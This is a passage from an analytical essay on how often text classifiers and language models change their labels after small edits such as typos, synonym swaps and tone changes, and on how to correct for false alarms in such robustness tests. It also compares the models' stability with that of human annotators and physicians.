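Morris and colleagues had found the same problem two years earlier with TextFooler, whose edits scored 3.28 out of 5 for preserving meaning, while those of a slower method scored 2.70. One TextFooler edit changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers asked people about meaning rather than similarity, because people may call two sentences similar if only a few words differ. In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before. When people saw original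 and edited film reviews mixed together, they told them apart 69 per cent of the time. This fell to 59 per cent, not far above guessing, under the stricter rules that cut TextFooler's success rate so sharply.

Later work has confirmed these findings for other search methods. Hauser and colleagues showed people the replaced words with and without the surrounding sentence, and for every method people tended to disagree that the meaning was the same. Some of these methods use BERT to find words that fit in a gap, but a word can fit the gap and mean something else. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that only a tiny fraction of the candidates from BERT or word vectors are real synonyms. WordNet, a database of word meanings, lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and the methods ignore which sense the text uses. One of the programs that Huang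 and colleagues ran made a similar mistake when it changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about a phone.

### The manual check by Cho and colleagues

Cho and colleagues checked a sample of violations that came mostly from ordinary edits and judged about 62 per cent to be real failures. They drew three violations at random for every combination of language model, task and relation, and three of the researchers divided the checking. The paper gives the total as 937 in one place and 967 in another. Their description of the testing tool and a later article by Terragni both use 937.

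Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. In question answering, 31 per cent of the false alarms arose because the similarity score rated two ways of saying that the answer is unknown as different. In relation extraction, 24 per cent arose because two different answers were both right. Inserting words and changing capital letters produced a high share of real failures on every task where the researchers tried them. Terragni concludes that false alarms are no worse for language models than for earlier language software, where published shares ranged from 0 to 57 per cent.

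A rough correction of the overall violation rate of 18 per cent is

18 × 0.62 ≈ 11 per cent

The sampling error of the 62 per cent would change this by only about half a point. The larger uncertainty comes from taking the same number of violations from each combination, although some relations produced thousands of violations and others hardly any. The right correction weights each relation by its violations:

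real failure rate = Σ vᵣsᵣ / Σ nᵣ

where nᵣ is the number of tests of relation r, vᵣ the number of violations and sᵣ the share of those that are real. Suppose that two relations have 1,000 tests each. The first has 300 violations, half of them real, and the second has 20, of which 90 per cent are real. An equal sample from both suggests that 70 per cent are real, which gives a corrected rate of 11.2 per cent. The true rate is (150 + 18)/2,000, or 8.4 per cent.

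The sample appears to differ from the full set of violations. When Cho and colleagues repeated the tests, 21 per cent of the real failures in the sample and 23 per cent of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs. If the sample were representative, the share for all violations would lie between these two figures, but it was 28 per cent. The published results don't show whether the true figure is above or below 11 per cent.

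The repeated runs also show that a violation can recur every time without being real. Keeping only the sampled violations that recurred in all ten runs would barely change the share that are real, which would be about 60 per cent. False alarms caused by a faulty edit were especially persistent, with 46 per cent recurring in all ten runs. The edited text is the same in each run, so a model that correctly responds to a changed meaning will usually do so again.

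### Automatic filters

Since reading every violation is slow, testers have tried to remove bad edits automatically. Huang and colleagues built a filter, also called AEON, that scores each edit for meaning and naturalness. The difficulty is that most words in the two texts are identical, so a similarity score for the whole text barely moves even if one crucial word changes. AEON therefore also compares short stretches around each changed word:

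similarity = 0.1 × lowest local score + 0.2 × average local score + 0.7 × score for the whole text

To measure naturalness, it hides each word in turn and records the probability that BERT assigns to the hidden word. Filtering by both scores reduced the share of false alarms from 44 to 26 per cent. This reduction may be slightly overstated, because the researchers seem to have chosen the cut-offs using the same 500 cases.

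The most detailed test of filtering is the August 2026 study by Chen and Besenk, which used four classifiers and three tasks. In one task, the classifiers sort software issues from GitHub into bugs, enhancement requests and questions. To find the most influential word in each text, the researchers hid each word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. They then deleted that word, or had the open language model gpt-oss-20b rewrite the text without it or with a weaker word in its place. In other tests they inserted misleading words.

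An edit x′ of a text x had to pass two filters. The first used a model trained on inference to check that each text follows from the other:

min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x)) > 0.08

Checking both directions matters because "The acting was superb but the plot was weak" entails "The acting was superb", while the reverse is false. The second filter compared the perplexity of the two texts, which measures how improbable their wording is according to the language model GPT-2:

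log(perplexity of x′ / perplexity of x) ≤ 0.3

This allows perplexity to rise by about 35 per cent. The table shows how often edits to the most influential word flipped the label, in per cent, before and after filtering.

| Texts and edit | DistilBERT | BART-large | Qwen with an output layer | Qwen that writes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word deleted | 17.57 → 1.71 | 18.31 → 1.51 | 15.40 → 2.79 | 12.73 → 0.86 |
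| Film reviews, rewritten | 7.10 → 2.54 | 5.67 → 2.28 | 5.52 → 2.83 | 4.30 → 1.81 |
| News, word deleted | 2.37 → 0.84 | 1.38 → 0.34 | 3.71 → 2.21 | 2.37 → 1.12 |
| News, rewritten | 1.56 → 0.86 | 0.85 → 0.43 | 2.52 → 1.96 | 18.73 → 14.42 |
| Software issues, word deleted | 4.03 → 2.42 | 3.79 → 2.37 | 2.78 → 1.85 | 4.62 → 2.35 |
| Software issues, rewritten | 11.08 → 8.48 | 10.49 → 7.45 | 8.70 → 6.62 | 8.31 → 5.89 |

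Filtering removed between 82 and 93 per cent of the flips from deleted words in film reviews, but less than 30 per cent of those from rewritten software issues. It also removed a larger share of flips on film reviews when the language model worked a misleading word into the text. DistilBERT's flip rate fell from 8.70 to 0.48 per cent on film reviews, and from 16.01 to 8.32 per cent on issues.

The rates after filtering appear to be shares of all generated edits, not only of those that passed the filters, though Chen and Besenk's description leaves this open. For words inserted into film reviews, every DistilBERT rate, before and after filtering, is a whole number of flips divided by 1,886. For example, 8.70 per cent is 164 flips and 0.48 per cent is 9. The same holds for BART-large with 1,893. Only about one in five percentages with two decimals would fit such a fraction by chance, and all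 twelve filtered rates do.

The later rates therefore understate how often a valid edit flips the label. The rate among accepted edits is

rate after filtering / share of edits accepted

In a sample covering all three tasks, the two filters together accepted 37.5 per cent of deletions and 80.6 per cent of rewrites. Based on these shares, DistilBERT's rate among accepted deletions in film reviews is about 4.6 per cent rather than 1.71 per cent. Its rate among accepted rewrites of software issues is about 10.5 per cent, slightly below the unfiltered 11.08 per cent. Both rates are estimates because the share accepted probably differs between tasks.

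### Do the filters agree with people?

Chen and Besenk also had annotators check 383 pairs of original and edited texts. The annotators saw the original text and its label, and judged whether the edited text kept that label and whether it was fluent. Discarding submissions that failed an attention check left 818 judgements, with only moderate agreement between annotators.

People judged whether the label was unchanged in 297 pairs, of which the entailment filter had accepted 189 and rejected 108. They judged it unchanged in 179 of the accepted edits (94.7 per cent) and 66 of the rejected ones, so most of the rejected edits were usable.

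Much of the fall in the rate for deletions seems to come from poor grammar rather than changed labels. People judged that 73.7 per cent of deletions kept the label but only 43.5 per cent were fluent. For rewrites, 89.8 per cent kept the label and 95.5 per cent were fluent. A classifier that flips on an ungrammatical sentence has still failed if the correct label has not changed, but whether the failure matters depends on whether people write such sentences. A fluency filter would presumably also reject many typos, which people make often.

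Even with an accuracy of 94.7 per cent, many reported flips could be false alarms, because flips are rare. Out of 1,000 accepted edits, about 53 would have changed the right label. In film reviews with a deleted word, DistilBERT flipped on only about 46 of 1,000 accepted edits. If it correctly changed its label on most of the 53, nearly all of these flips could be false alarms. In rewritten software issues, it flipped on about 105 of 1,000, so at least half of the flips should be real. To settle the question, people would have to read the accepted edits that caused a flip, not a sample of all edits.

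Some of the edits that Chen and Besenk print are doubtful. One changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and its scores pass both filters. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.08, where the number of remaining failures dropped sharply, without using human judgements. Other flips are clearly real. For example, BART-large misclassified issues once the word "bug" was gone, even though the rest of the text described an error.

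Newer language models have not solved the problem of invalid tests. Ludwick and Hsiao had Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, write tests for models that score texts on qualities such as toxicity and fluency. They compared their own system, which devises relations for each quality, with an older one that uses a fixed list. According to a panel of three GPT-5.2 verdicts, 57 per cent of the tests from the new system and 61 per cent from the old one were valid. For the new system, this share breaks down as

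0.81 × 0.71 × 0.99 ≈ 0.57

The factors are the share of relations that suited the quality, the share of edits that carried out a suitable relation, and the share of those for which the expected result applied. So most invalid tests came from edits that did not carry out the intended relation. These figures cover all tests, not just violations, and no person checked the panel's verdicts.

### Failures that the tests miss

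Correcting for false alarms can only lower a violation rate, but tests also miss failures. In 27 per cent of the tests by Cho and colleagues, the relation held even though the source answer was wrong. The figures for sentiment and inference are more useful here because those tasks are closer to text classification than the other two.

| | Inference | Sentiment | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source answer wrong, relation violated | 6% | 5% | 10% |
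| Source answer wrong, relation held | 23% | 13% | 27% |
| Share of wrong answers exposed | 21% | 28% | 27% |

A single test therefore exposed only about a fifth to a quarter of the wrong answers. A tester who applies many relations to each text probably misses a smaller share, because there are several chances to expose each wrong answer, though a model may repeat the same mistake on every version of the text.

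The tests also found failures that checking the model's answers against labels for the source texts would have missed. In 11 per cent of tests, the model classified the source text correctly but the relation failed. Some of these violations are false alarms, but in the others the model got the edited text wrong.

A faulty edit can hide a failure as well as cause a false alarm:

| | Classifier keeps its label | Classifier changes its label |
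|---|---|---|
| Right label stays the same | Two right answers, or the same mistake twice | Real failure |
| Right label changes | Missed failure | Usually a false alarm |

In the bottom left, the classifier gives the same label to two texts that need different ones, so at least one label must be wrong, yet the pair passes the test. Huang and colleagues had people read only the apparent failures, so their 44 per cent doesn't cover these cases. They may be common, because people in Chen and Besenk's check judged that about a quarter of deletions had changed the right label, but deleting a word flipped fewer than 19 per cent of labels for every classifier and task.

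### Do people give the same text the same label twice?

Invariance relations require perfect consistency, which people don't achieve either. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators labelled the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym replaced one word. They kept the same label for 85 per cent of the original texts, but for only 71 per cent of the texts that a search had first altered to make a classifier vulnerable to a single synonym. The study concludes that the synonyms preserved the sentiment in most cases. But flip rates of 15 and 29 per cent are high, and some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the synonym. To find out how many, one would have to know how often the annotators change their label when the text is identical.

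There is little evidence on this. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person and GPT-4o each labelled the topics of the same news articles twice. The study reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The person scored about 0.80 and GPT-4o scored 0.93. If two random labels would differ 90 per cent of the time, which is plausible when there are many topics, these scores mean that the person changed about 18 per cent of the labels and GPT-4o about 6 per cent. On this task, GPT-4o was clearly more consistent than the one person tested.

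In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators marked errors in 90 Italian descriptions of video clips and later repeated the work. The published precision and recall imply that they changed their verdict on 10 to 23 per cent of descriptions, depending on which of the eight most common kinds of error they were judging. Agreement scores can obscure how often verdicts change. The annotators changed their verdict on 20 per cent of descriptions both when judging grammar and when checking for missing names. Yet Cohen's kappa, which like alpha corrects for chance, was 0.56 for grammar and only 0.19 for missing names, because missing names were rarer.

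People seem to be even less consistent when they give scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored texts for subjectivity and later rescored some of them. Each annotator's second scores correlated more strongly with the other's second scores (0.678) than with their own first scores. This comparison exaggerates the inconsistency, because the researchers deliberately included texts on which the annotators had disagreed strongly among those to be rescored. But scores also changed on texts where the annotators had initially agreed, mostly by no more than 25 points.

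All of these tasks require a good deal of judgement, and people would surely be more consistent in deciding whether a message is an advertisement. But on a subjective task, a classifier that changes its label on 10 per cent of paraphrases may be at least as consistent as the person who labelled its training data. For medical triage, the relevant comparison is with physicians.

Annotators' inconsistency also affects the checks for false alarms, which depend on human labels. Suppose that there are two labels, that an edit changes the right one with probability t, and that the annotators give a wrong label with probability e. They will then report a changed label with probability

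t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

If e is 5 per cent, the 44 per cent that Huang and colleagues found corresponds to a true share of 43 per cent, so the annotators' mistakes hardly matter. But in Chen and Besenk's check, 5.3 per cent of accepted edits had a changed label, which would correspond to a true share of only 0.3 per cent. Their annotators saw the original label and probably made mistakes less than 5 per cent of the time, but the check didn't measure their error rate. Having the same people judge some unedited pairs would help estimate it.

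## Why do small edits change the label, and which inputs are most at risk?

An edit changes the label when it shifts the classifier's scores by more than the margin, the gap between the scores of the two most likely labels. Texts with a narrow margin are therefore most at risk. In a 2026 test of six language models on French texts, most of the right answers that turned wrong after an edit came from the quarter with the narrowest margins. Larger models often flip less after typos, but the effect of size is hard to separate from the effects of training and task.

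### From an edit to a flip

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network's layers combine these lists into a representation of the whole text, and the last layer turns that into a score for each label. Changing one letter changes at least one token, so all the later numbers shift slightly, including the scores.

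Let g be the score of the predicted label minus the score of the runner-up, and let Δ be the change that the edit makes to this gap. The runner-up overtakes the predicted label if

g + Δ < 0

The table shows this calculation for two invented reviews. In both, the same typo lowers the "positive" score by 0.5 and raises the "negative" score by 0.2, so Δ is −0.7.

| | Wide margin | Narrow margin |
|---|---|---|
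| Score of "positive" | 3.2 → 2.7 | 1.1 → 0.6 |
| Score of "negative" | 0.2 → 0.4 | 0.7 → 0.9 |
| Gap | 3.0 → 2.3 | 0.4 → −0.3 |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.95 → 0.91 | 0.60 → 0.43 |
| Label | Stays positive | Becomes negative |

Δ varies from edit to edit. If it followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, 21 per cent of edits would flip the second review's label and about one in a billion would flip the first's. Real edits sometimes cause much larger shifts than would be expected from a bell curve, so a wide margin gives less protection than in this example.

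Random variation between runs also shifts the scores. This may be why, in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, add-ons whose labels changed between identical runs also tended to get different labels when the prompt changed.

Margins are not comparable between models. Doubling all of a model's scores would make it look more confident, but it would also double every margin and every shift caused by an edit, so the same labels would flip.

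### Familiar words and rare pieces

A typo that a reader hardly notices can change the tokens a lot. A common word such as "superb" may be a single token that appeared in thousands of contexts in the training data. "Suprb" is probably not in the vocabulary, so the software would split it into pieces such as "sup" and "rb", which rarely occur together. The model then has to infer the word from the pieces and the surrounding text. Other edits produce a different word. In French, "d'une" ("of a") without its apostrophe becomes "dune", the word for a sand dune.

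Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, measured how much of a word's effect survives when it is misspelled. They compared three versions of each French text: the original, one with some words misspelled, and one without those words. For each version, they calculated the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's score. For all six models, misspelling the words reduced this gap, and removing them reduced it further. Their averages imply that misspelling removed between a fifth and a third of what the words had contributed to the gap.

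On inputs where misspellings turned a right answer wrong, two of the models would have done better with the misspelled words removed. This suggests that a misspelling can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison includes only inputs where the model got the misspelled version wrong.

### Cues that only go with the label

Even an edit that leaves every important word intact can shift the scores, because training rewards a classifier for using anything that correlates with the label. If most training articles from one news agency are about world affairs, the classifier learns to treat the agency's name as evidence for that topic, though the name tells a reader nothing about it. In one such case, Chen and Besenk found that deleting "(AFP)" from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic.

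The inference problems in HANS test for one such cue. In ordinary inference data, a hypothesis that repeats words from the premise usually follows from it, but HANS includes traps where it doesn't. For example, "If the doctor slept, the nurse left" contains the words "the doctor slept" but doesn't imply that the doctor slept. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* tested seven typed decision models on 86 traps in which the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise. The two models with fewer than a billion parameters got 16 and 21 per cent of them right, while the five larger models got between 73 and 95 per cent.

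A classifier that relies on words repeated across two sentences should be sensitive to typos, since a typo in one sentence breaks the match. This may be one reason heavy typos flipped 28 per cent of HANS labels for one of the two small models.

### Margins in the French study

Yu and colleagues also tested directly whether flips concentrate where the margin is narrow. They took 4,200 questions from seven French datasets, including product reviews, inference and mathematics, and used 3,360 of them for the main test. Each question has a fixed list of answers, and the software reads the model's probability for each one instead of having the model write a reply. They made two edited versions of each question, one light and one heavier, with the same kind of error in both, either missing apostrophes, missing accents or slips onto neighbouring keys. The light edits changed 2.5 or 5 per cent of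 the words and the heavier ones 5 or 10 per cent.

False alarms should be rare here because the software never altered numbers and avoided typos that produce another common word. Two language models also screened all the questions and people reviewed a sample, after which the researchers replaced only four questions.

For each model, the researchers sorted the questions it had answered correctly by the difference in probability between its top two answers, and divided them into four equal groups. The last two columns of the table, which I calculated from the published counts, give the share of correct answers that became wrong after the heavier edits. All figures are percentages.

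| Model | All flips, light edits | All flips, heavier edits | Right to wrong, narrowest quarter | Right to wrong, other three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.2 | 5.9 | 16 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.4 | 4.9 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.2 | 4.5 | 11 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.7 | 11.5 | 22 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.2 | 6.7 | 16 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 | 5.4 | 12 | 0.6 |

For every model, correct predictions in the quarter with the narrowest margins were at least five times as likely to become wrong as the rest. That quarter accounted for 63 to 94 per cent of these flips after the heavier edits and 73 to 97 per cent after the light ones. Flips are bound to be somewhat concentrated there, because a smaller shift can close a narrower margin. But if edits often caused shifts larger than most margins, the flips would be spread much more evenly across the four quarters.

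If the margin were used as a warning and only the questions in the narrowest quarter were passed to a person, more than a third of the right answers that Gemma 3 4B lost after heavier edits would be missed. Edits usually cause small shifts in these models, but occasionally very large ones. Over all questions, the heavier edits reduced the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one by 0.1 to 0.2 on average. Where a right answer turned wrong, the gap shrank by an average of 0.9 to 1.5 for the Qwen models and 3.4 to 3.8 for the Gemma models.

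### Typed decision models and typos

The audit of typed decision models compared six of them on its 450 inference problems and triage notes with heavy typos. The typos affected 20 per cent of the content words with three or more letters and never touched words such as "not". The audit also changed the order of the options on 450 inputs and added a second question about the text to the request on 900. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

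| Model | Parameters (billions) | Heavy typos | Options reordered | Two questions: multiple choice | Two questions: yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.4 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Tev1 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| d1 | 3 | 13.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tev1 | 4 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nimble | 9 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 15.2 | 4.7 |
| Clef-Flash | 9 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Clef | 27 | – | – | 0.8 | 13.7 |

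*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* concludes that robustness to typos improves steadily with model size, with the flip rate falling from 16.0 per cent for the smaller Tev1 to 6.0 per cent for Nimble. Two models don't fit this pattern. Laya is the smallest model, but its labels flipped less often than those of d1 and Clef-Flash. Clef-Flash's labels flipped more often than Nimble's, although both models have 9 billion parameters and belong to the Qwen3.5 family. The best evidence that size matters comes from the two Tev1 models, which share a developer and are also built on Qwen3.5. The larger model's labels flipped half as often as the smaller one's.

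Laya's low flip rate may partly reflect insensitivity to the input, since a model that gives the same answer to most inputs has few opportunities to flip. It labelled only 49 per cent of the triage notes correctly when choosing between three levels of urgency, and it predicted "entailment" for 76 per cent of the HANS problems, although that label was correct for only half of them.

The kind of text mattered more than the size of the model. The smaller Tev1 flipped often on HANS but hardly ever on triage notes, where the signs of urgency are redundant. For example, one note describes sudden facial droop and slurred speech, both signs of a stroke. The larger Tev1 gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care, and deleting any single word lowered this by less than 0.01 because the other signs remained.

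The low flip rate on triage notes may not hold for real notes. Software assembled the test notes from neutral filler and planted signs of illness, and real notes may contain fewer clear signs. The smaller Tev1 also labelled only 62 per cent of the test notes correctly, so many of its stable labels were wrong. Removing capitals and punctuation flipped this model's label on 11 per cent of the notes, far more than heavy typos did. These flips corrected more labels than they spoiled, raising accuracy by about 3 points.

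### The order of options and a second question

Reordering the options or adding a question leaves the text being classified unchanged, but it changes the network's input, so it can shift the scores as a typo does. The smaller Tev1 changed 9.8 per cent of its answers when the options were reordered, even though readers would consider the order irrelevant.

Adding a question affected the largest models most, the opposite of the pattern for typos. Nimble changed 15.2 per cent of its multiple-choice answers when the request also contained a related yes-or-no question. The official documentation encourages developers to put several questions in one request, because this saves computation. The length of the request wasn't the cause of the changes, because when the second question was only whether the text was in English, no model changed more than 0.7 per cent of its multiple-choice answers or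 1.8 per cent of its yes-or-no answers.

Some of the stability in the table comes from the software that runs the models, which processes each of Laya's questions separately. The smaller Tev1 changed many of its yes-or-no answers under an earlier version of this software, but stopped doing so after an update. Testers should therefore repeat the measurement whenever the software changes, even if the model stays the same.

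### Are the strongest current models stable?

The models in the French study and the audit are small compared with the best commercial ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 commercial models, including the strongest from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their test covers question answering rather than text classification, and it doesn't measure flips. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each.

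The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers (four tries at each of four questions) right for only 86 per cent of the groups. The group score reflects variation both between tries and between questions, and the scores for single questions help to separate the two. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on one try and right on all four tries for 97.5 per cent of questions, so repeating a question made almost no difference. Its group score was lower, at 92.4 per cent, mainly because one hard question among the four is enough to fail a group. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the three figures were 95.6, 93.8 and 80.5 per cent, so variation between tries mattered more.

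The 86 per cent therefore can't be converted into a flip rate of 14 per cent. Like strict accuracy, the figure falls as the number of versions grows. The versions may also have different right answers. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Pictures appear in 58 per cent of the questions, and about three quarters of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. On text-only questions, the nine best models got 83 to 97 per cent of the groups entirely right.

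Two findings by Kelly and colleagues probably apply to text classification. First, a model that can do a task may still fail on a particular version of it. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any wrong answer had errors on only one of the four variants. Often many models failed on the same variant. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. Second, strong models still follow misleading cues. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail the researchers had changed.

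These scores also depend on how much the model reasons before it answers. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra and two other models lost 18 to 20 points on whole groups, although several others lost almost nothing. A company that classifies millions of messages would probably choose a low setting to save money, so the published scores may overstate how well some models would perform there.

I expect the strongest models to change their labels less often on ordinary text than the models in the French study, because the strongest models make so few mistakes on a single try. This is a guess until someone gives them edited texts and compares the labels.

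### What the comparisons can't separate

The French study offers the clearest evidence on model size, since the flip rate fell with size in both families. However, the drop from 165 flips at 14 billion parameters to 151 at 32 billion is small enough to be chance. Size also doesn't predict the flip rate across families, since Gemma 3 27B flipped more often than the smaller Qwen3 14B.

Even within a family, a larger model may have had more or better training data. It is also usually more accurate, so it may have fewer narrow margins. The flip rates don't show whether larger models have wider margins or whether edits shift their scores less.

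The effect of a model's age is just as hard to isolate. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the share of groups that Anthropic's Claude Fable got entirely right rose from 49.7 per cent in version 5.1 to 73.7 per cent in version 5.2. The newer version may also differ in size, training data and method, and any of these could explain the gain.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data, test them on the same edited texts, and compare flip rates separately for each task. To isolate the effect of age, they would have to make a similar comparison between models of equal size from different generations. Without such experiments, a developer who chooses a larger or newer model to reduce flips should test it on the texts it will classify.

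## Are classifiers less stable than the professionals they assist?

Some language models lose more accuracy than physicians do when the wording of a medical case changes, while others are about as stable. In a September 2026 test of five models, three clearly lost more, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had matched the physicians on the original texts. The physicians also gave different answers to some of the edited cases.

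Comparing a classifier with professionals helps show whether an edit should have changed the label. Suppose a patient's message changes from "I have chest pain" to "I think I might have some chest pain". If physicians treat the second message as less urgent, the hedge may carry medical information, and a classifier that does the same hasn't clearly failed. If physicians treat both messages alike and the classifier doesn't, the classifier is probably reacting to something irrelevant. Neither inference is certain, because irrelevant details can influence physicians too.

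### Ten physicians and five language models

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they need a test, referral or other medical resource. The cases came from Reddit posts, messages from cancer patients, and two sets of cases written for medical exams or training. Including the edited versions, there were 6,232 scenarios.

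GPT-4o wrote four kinds of edit. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, and the researchers first excluded cases such as pregnancy, where gender matters medically. The other two changed the tone of messages that patients might write themselves. The "colourful" version of "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" was "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". The "uncertain" version of the same post replaced "Should I be worried?!" with "I'm not sure if I should be worried?"

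Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years of experience, read 2,454 of the scenarios, which covered 671 underlying cases. Three of them read each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority view of the three who read the original. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the three questions, in per cent, and the loss after each kind of edit, in percentage points. The last column averages all four edits but includes only cases where the physicians' majority gave the same answer before and after the edit.

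| | Accuracy before edits | Loss: gender | Loss: colourful tone | Loss: uncertain tone | Loss where physicians' majority stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.9 | 10.4 | 15.9 | 14.7 | 13.0 |
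| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 78.1 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 14.2 |

Only the Reddit posts and cancer messages had their tone edited, so the tone columns use the original versions of those texts as their baseline. Most figures in those two columns combine published results for the separate datasets and could be off by a few tenths.

GPT-4o lost twice as much accuracy as the physicians under colourful tone, but about the same amount under gender edits. Llama's losses matched the physicians' under both of these changes. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, lost less than the physicians under both tones, but its accuracy was low to begin with. A program that ignored the text and always gave the more common answer would score about 84 or 85 per cent on each question, which is better than MedGemma and DeepSeek did.

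### Do the physicians' losses mean anything?

The physicians' own votes define the correct answers for the original cases, which inflates their score before the edits. Suppose that each physician answers correctly with probability a, independently of the others. A physician disagrees with the majority of their own panel only when the other two outvote them, so

agreement with own panel = 1 − a(1 − a)

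The edited version goes to different physicians, whose votes did not help define the answer. The panel's majority is right with probability m = 3a² − 2a³, and a new physician agrees with it with probability

agreement with another panel = am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

If a is 0.894, the first formula gives 90.5 per cent, as in the table, and the second gives 86.9 per cent. The physicians' score would therefore fall by 3.6 points, more than it fell under gender edits, even if the edit had no effect. For the two datasets with tone edits, the same calculation gives an expected fall of about 5 points, roughly what the physicians lost under colourful tone.

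The physicians may therefore have been unaffected by the edits. The size of this bias is uncertain, however, because Gourabathina and colleagues also report that the physicians agreed with one another 92.7 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't fit an accuracy of 90.5 per cent and would imply a bias of only about half a point.

The models' answers don't define the labels, so this bias doesn't affect their losses. It makes the physicians look less stable than they were, so the true gap between them and GPT-4o is probably wider than it appears in the tone columns.

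### Selecting the cases where physicians agreed

An edit may accidentally change what care a patient needs. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. The physicians gained 0.8 points on these cases, while the models lost between 1.3 and 14.2.

The physicians' result is partly true by construction, because the researchers chose cases on which the physicians' majority was stable. The models' losses on these cases are more informative. Averaged over the four edits, GPT-4o's loss falls from about 6.4 points on all cases to 3.6 on the selected ones, while Qwen's and DeepSeek's losses barely change. Nearly half of GPT-4o's loss seems to come from cases where a second panel of physicians also contradicted the first. Some of these cases are probably borderline, and in others the edit may have changed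 the right answer. A model that agreed with the second panel on these cases would still count as wrong.

The study calls the remaining losses a lower bound on the models' sensitivity to surface features. That is too strong, as its limitations section suggests, because an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't prove that two texts are medically equivalent. A more worried tone might rightly make a case seem slightly more urgent, which could change the answer of a model with a narrow margin but not that of physicians who were already sure.

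*Sense and Sensitivity* also has no control for the effect of rewriting itself, such as the matched paraphrases that Yang and colleagues used. It therefore can't show whether the models reacted to the changes in gender and tone or would have reacted to any rewriting by GPT-4o.

DeepSeek's results are odd enough to warrant replication. On the dataset of short training cases, swapping the patient's gender reduced its accuracy in judging whether the patient needs a visit from 85.1 to 58.2 per cent. Its accuracy fell by about the same amount under every kind of edit, which suggests that it wasn't responding to gender or tone in particular. A technical difference between the runs on original and edited cases could produce the same pattern.

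About a quarter of the expected model answers are missing from the largest dataset, but none are missing from the dataset with the training cases, so missing answers are not the explanation.

### Flips by physicians and models

The study doesn't report flip rates for the models, but it does report that the physicians' majority answer changed in 9 to 12 per cent of cases for the question about a visit and in 23 to 27 per cent for the question about managing at home. Some of these changes must be due to different physicians reading the two versions. A second panel would have to read the unedited cases to measure that share.

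The flip rate can't be smaller than the change in accuracy, so the models' drops in accuracy give a minimum flip rate. The table applies this to the question about a visit, for the about 223 cases with tone edits. All figures are percentages.

| | Colourful tone | Uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' majority, measured | 12 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, at least | 14 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, at least | 17 | 20 |
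| DeepSeek-R1 32B, at least | 20 | 23 |

Qwen and DeepSeek were clearly less stable than the physicians on this question. GPT-4o probably was too, although its minimum under colourful tone is only about five flips more than the physicians had. The minimums for Llama and MedGemma are below 5 per cent, too low to show whether they were less stable. On the question about managing at home, no model's minimum exceeds the physicians' rate, so any of the models could have been more stable than the physicians.

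All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models generally make fewer mistakes, but these results don't show how those models compare with physicians.

### Missed care and unnecessary care

Accuracy gives equal weight to two very different errors, so Gourabathina and colleagues measure them separately. Harm is mainly failing to recommend care that a patient needs, and overburden is recommending care that a patient doesn't need. They report that most models caused more overburden than physicians did, often even more after edits. Qwen caused less overburden than several other models on the question about managing at home, but much more harm under some edits.

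The size of both errors can be estimated from two published measures. Let π be the share of patients who need a visit, s the share of those patients whom a model sends to a clinician, and t the share of the other patients whom it correctly doesn't send. Then

accuracy = πs + (1 − π)t

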